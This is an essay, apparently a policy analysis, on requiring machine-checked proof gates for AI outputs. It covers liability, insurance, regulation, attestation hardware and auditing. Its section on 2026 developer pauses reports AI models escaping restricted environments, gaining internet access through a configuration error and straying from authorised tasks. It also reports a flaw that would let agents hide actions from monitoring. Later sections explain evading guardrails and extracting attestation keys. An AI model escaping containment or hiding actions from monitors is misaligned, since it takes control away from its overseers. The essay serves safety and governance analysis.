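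The test also implies that cheaper proofs raise the standard of care. If a proof would prevent $50,000 of expected harm, a firm could reasonably skip it at a cost of $200,000, but skipping it would become careless if the cost fell to $40,000. The firm could not necessarily defend itself by saying that its rivals skip proofs too. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, Hand's court held a tugboat company liable for failing to carry working radios, which would have warned of a storm, even though few tugs carried them.

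The effect on a race could be large, but it depends almost entirely on what courts consider reasonable care. In the earlier example of two firms and one gate, a disaster also does 300 units of harm to outsiders. If courts treated the gate as reasonable care, an ungated winner would owe outsiders 300 in a disaster and a gated winner would owe them nothing. Winning would then be worth 98 units with the gate and 60 without it. Each firm would use the gate even if doing so lowered its chance of winning by up to 19 percentage points against an ungated rival, or up to 32 points against a gated one. If courts accepted ordinary testing as reasonable care, those limits would fall back to about 4 points.

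The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes producers pay for certain harms caused by defects, such as injuries and property damage, even if the producers were careful. That gives a medical-software vendor a direct reason to prevent errors. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it does little for a bank whose AI agent makes a bad trade.

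In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed new US federal rules for the most advanced AI. He wanted fault-based liability to continue alongside them, so that following the rules would not protect a company from being sued. This would be a useful safeguard for gates, because a vendor that installed one with an empty specification only to satisfy a regulator could still be sued for negligence.

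Amodei also rejects the idea that liability is enough without regulation. The blogger thezvi agrees with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and says that liability does not give companies the right incentives. One reason is that a victim has to show who caused the harm, which may be very difficult if several companies' AI agents were involved. Another is that bankruptcy caps a company's loss. A lawsuit also comes years later, when a start-up's founders may already have sold their shares.

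Insurance premiums can make a firm pay part of the expected cost of a disaster in advance. In the two-firm example, an insurer that covered the harm to outsiders could charge 24 units less for a gated product, and the firm would save that money in the first year whether or not a disaster ever happened.

This works only if the insurer can tell a good gate from a bad one. Someone has to read the specification, and there may be too few past losses to show how much the gate reduces risk. An insurer might instead give a discount for any product sold as "verified", which would reward weak specifications. Shared specifications could also lead to many claims at once. If hundreds of hospitals relied on the same faulty drug table, an insurer that had treated them as separate risks could fail.

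The insurance also helps only if firms buy it, and those with little to lose have the least reason to. A hospital can require it in a contract, as many customers already do with builders, but people outside the contract cannot.

### What AI developers gave up in 2026

Leading AI companies accepted delays for safety in 2026, although no law forced them to. None of the delays involved a proof requirement, so they are evidence about how much time a developer will give up, not about gating itself.

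OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its restricted environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters.

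OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says that the September pause did real competitive harm. The company wants shared standards so that cautious developers are not at a disadvantage.

Anthropic moved in both directions during the year. In February it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, that a leader takes only the precautions its lead allows.

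On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called this substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

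In Gan's model, a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. This implies, roughly, that a six-week delay against an equal rival lowers a laboratory's chance of winning from 50 to about 47.4 per cent, and an 11-day pause lowers it to about 49.3 per cent. A selfish firm would give up as much as 4.1 points to cut its risk of disaster from 10 to 2 per cent, which is more than the 2.6 points lost in the longer delay, but it would give up only 0.4 points if the risk were just 1 per cent. So Anthropic's decision makes commercial sense if its managers consider the danger serious. However, the 2.5 rests on an assumed scenario, and six weeks may now matter more, because METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

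Investors did not punish the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company had completed a record $81 billion share offering. One day's trading proves little, especially as rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend. But the episode weakens the assumption that a public company's shareholders will always object to caution.

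Anthropic was also under pressure. According to Nolan, more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that the company was not a safe AI laboratory. Such critics can judge a six-week delay much more easily than a specification.

Amodei believes that good practices can spread through competition for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become more interested in it. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. But thezvi argues that neither company has fully kept that promise, since such access is expensive and exposes trade secrets. Companies could also resist a gate if its specification revealed how a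 product worked.

The companies have been more cautious about committing to repeated delays. Amodei suggested a legally required waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model could help develop the next one, but Anthropic will try only 14 days on its own. The gap is a fairly direct sign of how much more a company will accept under a common rule. Anthropic also planned to publish a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). A gate would resemble the waiting period more than the pause, since it would burden every release.

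AI developers probably have the strongest reason to buy proofs voluntarily for containment. An escape harms the developer itself, nobody can undo an attack on another company, and "no connection to the internet" is a narrow property that one system can enforce for every training run. HACMS showed that a verified kernel could confine attackers who already controlled part of a machine.

OpenAI relied on testing instead. Before it resumed training, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found and tightened its network controls. METR and Redwood Research separately found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes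 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

A proof about the containment software alone might not have prevented the September escape, because the model got out through a configuration error. The proof would also have had to cover the configuration, and OpenAI would have had to recheck it whenever an engineer changed the network.

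## What a legal requirement would change

If a law required competing firms to install a gate, the firms it covered would no longer be at a disadvantage to each other for having one. They would still have to pay for the gate, and firms the law didn't cover would still have an advantage over them.

Suppose three evenly matched firms compete for a prize of 100, and a law can bind only two of them. As in the earlier two-firm example, a gate cuts the winner's risk of disaster from 10 to 2 per cent, and an ungated firm is 1.5 times as likely to win as a gated one.

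| Firms with gates | Each gated firm expects | Each ungated firm expects | Risk of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 30.0 | 10% |
| One | 24.5 | 33.8 | 8% |
| The two that the law binds | 28.0 | 38.6 | 5.4% |
| All three | 32.7 | – | 2% |

A law that binds two of the three firms nearly halves the risk. Each bound firm loses only 2 units, compared with 5.5 if it gated alone. But both would still earn more if nobody gated, so they have a reason to lobby against the law. The firm the law doesn't cover gains most. If the law covered all three, each would gain 2.7 units, minus whatever it spent on specifications.

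*The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits* attributes the weakening of AI companies' voluntary commitments to this kind of coordination problem, not to a lack of goodwill. It calls for external standards, independent audits and an authority that can block the release of a model that fails. Unlike proof-gating, this would apply to whole models instead of individual outputs and would rely on audits.

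How many firms escape the requirement depends on what the law regulates. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, considers it broadly feasible to regulate the use of AI within a country, but much harder to regulate the development of more capable AI around the world. A gate on products mostly regulates use. A foreign company that sells payment agents to European banks has to follow European rules wherever its offices are. But it keeps its advantage in other markets and in the AI systems it uses for its own research.

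Some firms escape the requirement because they are small. A $500,000 specification costs a company with sales of $500 million 0.1 per cent of its annual revenue, but it costs a start-up with sales of $1 million half of its revenue. The start-up may have to close unless the law exempts it, in which case it can undercut its larger rivals with an ungated product.

### Formal proof in older safety rules

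Regulators and standards bodies in other industries have dealt with formal proof for decades. Few of their rules make it compulsory.

| Standard | Field | Status of formal methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DO-178C with DO-333 | Civil aircraft | Acceptable in place of some testing, if the manufacturer chooses |
| EN 50128 | Railway signalling | Recommended at safety levels 1 and 2, "highly recommended" at 3 and 4 |
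| IEC 61508 | Industrial safety systems | Recommended above the lowest safety level |
| ISO 26262 | Cars | Recommended |
| Common Criteria 3.1 | Security products | Compulsory near the top of a seven-level scale |

Manufacturers get approval for aircraft software mainly by following DO-178C. Its strictest level covers software whose failure could be catastrophic. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of one verification tool, reports that certifying a complex system at this level costs more than $25 million and typically takes at least five years, with each engineer producing 3 to 12 lines of code a day. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that testing and reviewing aircraft software accounts for more than half of all development costs.

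DO-333, a supplement published in 2011, lets proofs replace part of this work. It applies only when a manufacturer decides to use formal methods, according to *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020).

One example is a function that limits rudder commands to 25 degrees in either direction. A tester might run it on commands of 10, 25 and 40 degrees. For a proof, an engineer writes the requirement as a formula: the output equals the command if the command is within the limits, and the nearer limit otherwise. A tool then proves that the code satisfies the formula for every possible command.

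Airbus calls this "unit proof". *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that the company replaced conventional unit tests with it for some safety-critical software on the A380, A400M and A350. Airbus has not published its savings. Industry surveys give typical savings of 30 to 50 per cent, but companies whose proofs went badly may be less likely to appear in them. Dassault Aviation reported a more modest saving of about one person-month for each release of its flight software, because it has to check every release for robustness.

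Under EN 50128, which a newer standard has been replacing since 2023, a signalling company can decline to use a "highly recommended" technique if it justifies the choice. This puts more pressure on the company than DO-333 puts on an aircraft manufacturer.

The Common Criteria come closest to a real proof requirement. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) reports that formal methods used to be compulsory from level 5+ upwards, but that version 3.1 raised the threshold to 6+. Most customers never ask for certification that high, so companies can sell their products without a proof, and the requirement has never applied to all competitors.

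The same paper concludes that formal methods have not spread widely, even though several standards now allow them. Allowing proofs seems to help mainly firms that already have large testing bills and specialists to write the proofs.

### What AI law requires in late 2026

None of the main laws on advanced AI requires a machine-checked proof, but a developer could offer one as evidence under most of them.

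The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. Developers of these models must test them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. They can demonstrate compliance by following an approved code of practice or, once one exists, a European standard. A developer that follows neither must show by other adequate means that it complies. A proof that a model's containment software blocks every unauthorised connection could be part of its evidence.

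California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Neither state requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, but Illinois does. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois requirement as a shift from making companies document their processes to making them show that they work.

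The version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Illinois Senate passed covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a framework and comply with it. From 2028, an outside auditor must check every year whether the developer has "substantially complied". The developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

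A company could use this law to make its own gating promise enforceable. Suppose its framework states that no AI agent may change the company's network without an accepted proof that the training systems remain isolated. The company would then have to keep this promise, an auditor would check that it did, and a materially false statement about it would be illegal. This would give rivals that keep their own gates only as long as others do more reason to trust the promise.

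But the law also gives companies a reason to promise little, because a developer whose framework never mentions proofs cannot break a promise about them. A developer that has promised proofs can withdraw the promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The auditor must know about the safety of frontier models but not about formal methods, so it might confirm that a gate was running without noticing that the gate's specification required almost nothing.

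California has also created a role for private auditors. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the governor signed a law on "independent verification organizations" on 9 September. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, written before the final amendments, an audit could test an AI system against state law or an "advanced safety standard". If such a standard included proofs, auditors would have a reason to check them.

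Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) lists four layers of control in the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The internal controls should ensure, among other things, that models do not hack or otherwise access technical systems in unintended ways. A gate on network access could be one such control.

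The accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies are to develop standards together. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Whether those standards mention proofs could matter beyond the six signatories, because Arnold & Porter warn that customers may write voluntary standards into contracts and that courts may treat them as evidence of reasonable care. The accord also raises the possibility of turning its four layers into law.

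### Cheap proofs first, or the requirement?

Some writers think regulators can require only what firms can already do at a reasonable price. Hyperdimensional's *Science, Standards, Laws* quotes American brake rules, under which a heavy vehicle must be able to slow from 40 to 20 miles an hour ten times in a row at a fixed rate. It argues that nobody knows enough about AI models to write comparable rules for them. Lawfare has published serious doubts that the technical standards behind the EU's AI Act are feasible. Even *Certified Safe* (2024), which favours requiring government approval for frontier AI, treats a requirement as untenable if developers cannot show that they meet it.

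AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* takes the opposite view, arguing that regulation can encourage the research needed to find AI's equivalent of the three-point seat belt, which it acknowledges nobody has yet invented. A proof requirement might work the same way. Thousands of firms would suddenly need better provers and shared specifications, so more companies would invest in making them.

Aviation offers a partial test of whether companies adopt proof before a standard has detailed rules for it. Airbus used unit proof for the A380, which entered service in 2007, four years before DO-333 provided such rules. In rail, the driverless line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998, three years before the first edition of EN 50128. Engineers had developed its safety software with the B method, turning a specification into code in small steps and proving each one. In both industries, writers of standards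 drew on techniques that companies had already used successfully.

The aviation case also supports AI Frontiers' argument. Airbus had a reason to replace its tests with proofs only because regulators demanded so much evidence that testing had become very expensive. The requirement for evidence created demand for proofs without mandating them. *An experimental Study using ACSL and Frama-C* (2015) expected that Airbus's example could lead to an obligation to use formal methods for highly critical software. In 2026, *ESBMC* still described proofs as a partial substitute for testing.

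The Common Criteria made formal methods compulsory from level 5+ but later relaxed the requirement. This is some evidence that requiring proofs directly doesn't make them cheap. But few companies needed certification at that level, so the requirement may have created too little demand to lower the price. The case doesn't show what would happen if a whole market had to comply.

Limits on car emissions are a better test of a rule that binds a whole market. In 1970, the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut certain pollutants by about 90 per cent within five or six years, a cut that existing technology could not achieve. Regulators had to extend the deadlines, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. Congress had set a limit on exhaust gases, which inspectors could measure, and left the choice of technology to the industry.

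These cases favour a demanding standard of evidence over a law that names proofs as the method. The number of trials that testing requires helps explain why. If a system fails independently in each trial with probability *p*, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need this probability to be at most 0.05, which requires about 3/*p* trials without a failure.

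| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Cost at 10 cents a trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $300 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $300,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $300 million |

A proof costs the same in all three rows. A developer that had to rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand would run the tests, while one that had to rule out a rate of one in a billion would look for a proof. The proof would still depend on a world model, so the developer would need separate evidence that the model was accurate to the same standard.

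Current AI laws set no such standard. A developer in Illinois has to write a framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit. A proof would not let it avoid any of those expenses, so it would usually be an extra cost, whereas under DO-178C a proof can save money. These laws are unlikely to encourage the use of proofs as aviation rules did unless they require much more demanding evidence.

How much the dispute matters also varies by product. AI can already prove many small programs correct for about a dollar each, so a legislature could require proofs for an agent's spending limit without waiting for better provers. Requiring proofs for a chatbot's advice on a family quarrel would be premature whatever they cost, because nobody can write the specification.

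### When a weak rule lowers safety

A requirement can also make a product less safe, because one company may leave the safety work to another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for one market. The specialist might be a vendor that turns a language model into an allergy checker for hospitals.

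The developer first brings the product to some level of safety, and the specialist can then raise it. In the paper's simplest example, adding *x* units of safety costs a company *x*², each unit of safety in the finished product adds one unit of revenue, and the companies share revenue equally. The model treats performance the same way, but in this example performance and safety don't affect each other.

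Each company receives half a unit of revenue for every unit of safety it adds, so without regulation it chooses *x* to maximise

*x*/2 − *x*².

The best choice is 0.25. Both companies add that much, and the finished product has a safety level of 0.5.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.4, which is below the 0.5 it already reaches. The developer can now stop its safety work, knowing that the specialist must bring the product up to 0.4. It earns 0.4/2 = 0.2 from safety if it stops, compared with 0.5/2 − 0.25² = 0.1875 if it carries on as before. So it stops, the specialist does the minimum, and the law lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.4.

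| Legal minimum | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist has the same perverse effect. A minimum above 0.5 forces the specialist to make the product safer than it would otherwise be.

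A law that binds both companies, as in the last row, gets them out of a prisoner's dilemma and raises safety and profits. Laufer and colleagues prove that a weak minimum can backfire in every version of their model with quadratic costs, if the companies would have worked on both safety and performance without a law. In simulations, it could still backfire when the companies bargained over how to divide the revenue.

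The model treats safety as a single quantity that either company can contribute to, which matters when the rule requires a gate. If a developer stops teaching its model about drug allergies, the vendor's gate will still block every output that violates the specification. The vendor will face more refusals, but patients will be worse off only in the cases the specification leaves out. One such case is the penicillin allergy that the hospital's first drug list failed to connect with amoxicillin, where a model taught about allergies might have recognised the danger.

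Requiring proofs only from vendors is therefore riskiest when the specification is narrow and the developer currently prevents many harms it doesn't cover. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by giving the developer its own duties, such as testing its model on medical tasks.

### Meeting a proof rule with an empty specification

A law that required only "a machine-checked proof" would be easy to satisfy, since even the allergy checker that always returned an empty list would comply.

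If the law required proof gates, competition would push vendors toward trivial specifications. A vendor with a thorough specification would pay more, ship later and refuse more outputs than a rival with a trivial one, although both would comply with the law. Vendors would then compete by weakening their specifications instead of by omitting the gate.

Penalties could help if auditors recognised bad specifications and fines were large enough. Suppose a trivial specification saves a firm $400,000 and an auditor catches it one time in five. The fine must then exceed $2 million to make cheating unprofitable. California's frontier law caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, so a proof rule with the same cap would deter this firm only if auditors caught more than two in five such specifications.

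Aviation software has a safeguard against this problem. Under DO-178C, a manufacturer has to show that the detailed requirements it checks its code against follow from the requirements for the whole system. A reviewer can ask which detailed requirement makes the aircraft respond to the pilot. An AI rule could work the same way. A vendor of allergy checkers would have to start from the requirement that the program warn doctors about dangerous prescriptions, then show how each clause of its specification contributes. The empty list would fail this review because no clause requires a warning.

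Regulators could also apply Lahiri's completeness test, using wrong outputs that the vendor has not seen.

Alternatively, a public body could write the minimum specification itself. *Certified Safe* recommends that requirements be demonstrable, specific and comprehensive, but these aims conflict when the requirements have to be proved. A spending limit is specific and easy to demonstrate but covers only one kind of harm, while "do no harm to patients" is comprehensive but impossible to prove. A realistic public specification would list narrow properties, and the regulator would need other rules for everything else.

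### Subsidies, taxes, purchasing and liability

Governments can also encourage gates without requiring them, by offering a subsidy that covers what a firm loses by gating. In the two-firm example with a 10-point gate, a firm gives up 5.8 units if it gates against an ungated rival and 5 units if it gates against a gated one. A payment of slightly more than 5.8 units to each firm that gates would therefore persuade both to gate, whatever each expected the other to do. If a disaster also did 300 units of harm to outsiders, the government would spend about 11.6 units to save them 24 units.

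Whether this is affordable depends on the size of the prize. Each firm would need about $580,000 if the prize were a product worth $10 million, and $58 billion if it were leadership in advanced AI worth $1 trillion. A rule that applied to every firm could produce the same result for the cost of enforcing it.

In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose using the tax system to promote AI safety. They argue that AI laboratories spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capabilities as on safety. Their plan would give a tax credit for safety research, offer consumers incentives to buy secure products, and take tax benefits back from unsafe developers. They think this would not handicap American firms in a race with China, because capability research would remain profitable.

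A research tax credit would suit work on shared specifications and better provers, but it would have to be large to change a firm's decision about a particular gate. The medical-software vendor in the earlier example would have to pay $200,000 for a proof worth $50,000 to it. A 20 per cent credit would lower the price to $160,000, and the vendor would still refuse unless the credit were at least 75 per cent. A start-up without taxable profits would gain nothing unless the government paid the credit in cash. The credit would also do little about delay, because a tax refund would not bring back customers who left during six months of specification work.

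An advantage of public purchasing is that the buyer can write the specification, which prevents vendors from winning with an empty one. Suppose a health service buys allergy checkers for 200 hospitals. Its doctors and pharmacists write the specification and the drug table once, and only vendors with an accepted proof can bid. If the winner would make $600,000 in profit, a vendor with a one-in-three chance of winning can expect $200,000 from bidding, which is more than the $150,000 gap between the proof's price and its value. The Paris Métro's operator is publicly owned, so line 14 shows that a public buyer can support proved software. But this approach works only where governments are large customers, and a vendor may still sell an ungated version to everyone else.

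Lawmakers have also considered protecting careful developers from lawsuits. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an early version of the bill on private auditors would have given civil immunity for harm caused by an AI product if an approved private body had certified it. A separate Illinois bill would shield developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they meet conditions that include publishing a safety protocol.

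Giving gates such protection could be worse than offering no incentive. Suppose the medical vendor's product has a 2 per cent chance of causing $50 million of harm, which a proof would reduce to 1 per cent. The vendor bears a tenth of the harm, so it expects to lose $100,000 without the proof and $50,000 with it. If the proof also brought immunity, the vendor's expected loss would fall to zero, and the proof would be worth $100,000 to it instead of $50,000. That is still less than the $200,000 the proof costs. But proving a trivial specification might cost only a few thousand dollars, and if that earned the same immunity, it would also be worth $100,000 to the vendor. The vendor would then choose the trivial proof, leaving patients with the original 2 per cent risk and no right to sue if they were harmed.

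## Whether rivals could check each other's gates

A firm that keeps its gate only as long as its rival does needs to know whether the rival still has one. In the repeated version of the two-firm game, if cheating went unnoticed for three releases, gates survived only when firms were much more patient. Within one country, a regulator can demand records and fine anyone who falsifies them. Rival companies and rival governments have no such power over each other.

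Proofs are unusual in that a rival can check them without trusting the company that produced them. Suppose two vendors of hospital allergy checkers agree to release only proved programs. If one sends the other a report of successful tests, the recipient has to trust that the sender chose the test cases fairly and reported every failure. If it sends the program, the specification and the proof instead, the recipient can run a proof checker, even one it wrote itself.

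In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding plan of a British research programme on gates, Dalrymple (2024) hoped to use this advantage internationally. The programme would publish its proof-checking platform as open-source software so that countries and companies could verify certificates from each other's AI systems and confirm that the systems met agreed norms.

But a vendor with a valid proof can still cheat. It could show its rival the proved program and sell hospitals a different one. It could give an override that skips the gate to a large customer who complains about refusals. Or it could choose a specification so weak that a program that never warns anybody would pass. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the same programme's revised plan of May 2026, treats program swapping as an open problem. A regulator, for example, needs good reason to trust that a vendor's proof applies to the system in question.

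### Attestation by secure hardware

Anyone can calculate a fingerprint of a program, a short number that changes if even one character of the program changes. The rival can therefore calculate the fingerprint of the program whose proof it checked. To confirm that the hospital is running the same program, it also needs the fingerprint of the program running there, and it can't rely on the vendor to report that truthfully.

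Some computers can report, without the vendor's help, which program they are running. This is called remote attestation. The computer runs the program in an isolated area that the machine's operator cannot tamper with, and signs the program's fingerprint with a key that the operator cannot read.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, applied remote attestation to AI agents. They presented the work at a workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Their safeguards, or guardrails, were programs that screen an agent's answers for harmful content or false claims, not proof checkers. The developer puts a public guardrail into the isolated area, along with a public wrapper program that handles everything entering and leaving the agent. The developer then loads its own agent, which stays secret. Each answer goes through the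 following steps:

1. The hardware has already recorded *m*, the fingerprint of the wrapper and guardrail, when they were loaded.
2. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and calculates *d*, a fingerprint of the user's request *x* and the answer *r* together.
3. The hardware signs a document containing *m* and *d*.
4. The user checks the signature, calculates *m* from the published code and *d* from the request and answer, and compares them with the document.

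If everything matches, the published guardrail ran on this request and produced this answer. Jin and colleagues tried to cheat 210 times by changing a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the signed document or the answer itself, and the check exposed every attempt. These simple attacks tested whether the system worked as designed, but not whether a skilled attacker could break the hardware.

The secure version was somewhat slower:

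| Task | Ordinary machine | Secure hardware | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screening for harmful content | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Answering those requests | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Checking facts | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Answering factual questions | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Signing the document took another 98 milliseconds, and the user needed 5 milliseconds to check it. Response times varied widely between requests, so the percentages are rough.

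The secure machine cost 19.2 cents an hour to rent, 18.5 times as much as a typical ordinary machine that could run the agent. That is about $1,700 a year instead of $90, which almost any company could afford. These figures exclude the language model, which ran on an outside service. A firm that also had to attest to the model would pay more.

The attestation proves that a safeguard ran, but it doesn't prove that the answer was safe. In the experiments, the content screen caught only 54 per cent of unsafe material, and 41 per cent of what it flagged was harmless. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and find wording that gets past it. Jin and colleagues describe a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting a valid proof. They warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

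If a proof-gate replaced the guardrail, the signed document would show that a particular gate, with a particular specification, had accepted the output. Clever wording can't get an invalid proof past a sound checker, so the gate would have no direct equivalent of the screen's failure to catch 46 per cent of unsafe material. A weak specification would still let bad outputs through, but the specification's fingerprint would be part of *m*, so the vendor could not secretly replace a strong specification with a weak one.

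Attestation also requires trusting the hardware. In these experiments, that meant trusting Amazon's cloud service to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. Two American vendors that already use Amazon's cloud might accept this, but a Chinese ministry probably would not, since the US government could force Amazon to sign a false statement. A government that wanted to deceive a rival could also spend months trying to extract the keys from a machine in its own building. In 2018, researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel processors using an attack called Foreshadow.

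### Outputs that go around the gate

An attested answer has passed the gate, but the vendor may also produce answers that have not. Jin and colleagues built a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram in which anyone chatting with the agent could request the signed document before relying on its advice. If users routinely ignored answers without this document, the developer would gain little by skipping the guardrail.

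The same approach works for a gate when the people receiving the outputs have a reason to insist on one. A hospital could set its computers to reject any allergy checker that lacks an attested proof, and a bank could do the same with an AI agent's payments. The vendor couldn't bypass these checks because it wouldn't control them. This is close to Necula and Lee's original design, in which the operating system that would run the code checked the proof.

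Relying on customers to reject outputs without a valid certificate does not work for outputs that never leave the company. If an AI agent writes code for the company's own research, no customer receives the code, so none can reject it. In a race to build more powerful AI, a company could skip the gate for this internal work and gain a large lead while every product it sold carried a valid certificate.

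### Hiding trade secrets

A rival needs to see a program to check an ordinary proof about it, and few vendors would allow that. The proof can also reveal how the program works.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. A friend wants to convince him that they differ without telling him which is red. He hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and she would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, he has good reason to believe her but still doesn't know which ball is red.

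A vendor could use the mathematical version of this to show that a secret program with a stated fingerprint has a proof that the checker would accept. Attestation could then show that the hospital is running the program with that fingerprint, without the rival ever seeing the code.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required, because the vendor has to turn every step of the checker's work into cryptography. Jin and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs about the properties of AI models as prohibitive and present secure hardware as the efficient alternative. Proving a statement about a small program takes less computation than proving one about a whole language model. zkPi, a research system published in 2024, produces zero-knowledge versions of Lean proofs, but it could handle only about one in seven theorems from Lean's main mathematical library within a limit of four and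 a half minutes each. Ammann lists zero-knowledge proofs and confidential computing among the fields that could help, but says they need further work to suit the scale of the problem.

The vendor also has to make the specification public, or at least show it to somebody the rival trusts. Otherwise the rival learns only that the program meets some specification, which might be so weak that an empty list satisfies it. But the specification may reveal what the product does and which cases its designers worried about.

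### What auditors would have to do

Only someone who understands hospitals can judge whether an allergy checker's specification is good enough. An outside auditor could read the specification in confidence, test it on wrong outputs the vendor has not seen, and tell the rival only whether it passed. Ammann points out that as machines do more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to audit those carefully.

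Auditors can also look for outputs that skipped the gate. An auditor needs to sample about 3,000 outputs to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a vendor that lets one in 1,000 through unchecked. But the sample must come from all the outputs, and a vendor that runs ungated work on a second set of machines will leave those machines out of the records it hands over. To find them, the auditor would need access to the vendor's data centres, network and computing bills, which is much more intrusive than checking a proof.

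Jin and colleagues doubt that auditors can solve the problem for AI agents in general. They argue that developers will not open their agents to public audits, and that no auditor is trusted on every platform where agents operate. This objection is fair for thousands of small developers but weaker for the few leading companies, which have already promised to admit outside evaluators. Rival states would have to negotiate the choice of auditor. Nuclear arms-control treaties have solved a similar problem by letting each side send its own inspectors, though inspectors would find copies of a program harder to count than missiles.

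### ARIA's attempt to win agreement

Even perfect checks would be useless unless the rivals wanted to gate. The main attempt to make them want to is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the British research agency ARIA started in 2024 under David Dalrymple. Its theory was that governments and companies rejected gated AI because they thought it would take decades to develop and earn very little in the meantime. They might change their minds if they saw a gated system run part of the economy better than existing methods, so the plan was to demonstrate this in at least one field where full use would be worth billions of pounds, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing supply chains.

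Dalrymple supported the theory with a model of two powers that each choose between racing with ordinary AI and using advanced AI only with safety guarantees. In a simplified version, which gives nearly the same results, winning the race safely is worth 1, while a disaster or a rival's victory is worth 0. Racing ends in disaster half the time, and using AI with guarantees never does.

If both powers race, each wins half the time and half of those victories end in disaster, so each expects 0.25. If only one races, it almost certainly wins, and it expects 0.5. If both hold back, they share the benefits, and each gets α, the fraction of AI's value that remains after the cost of restraint. There are then three possibilities:

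- If α is below 0.25, both prefer the race.
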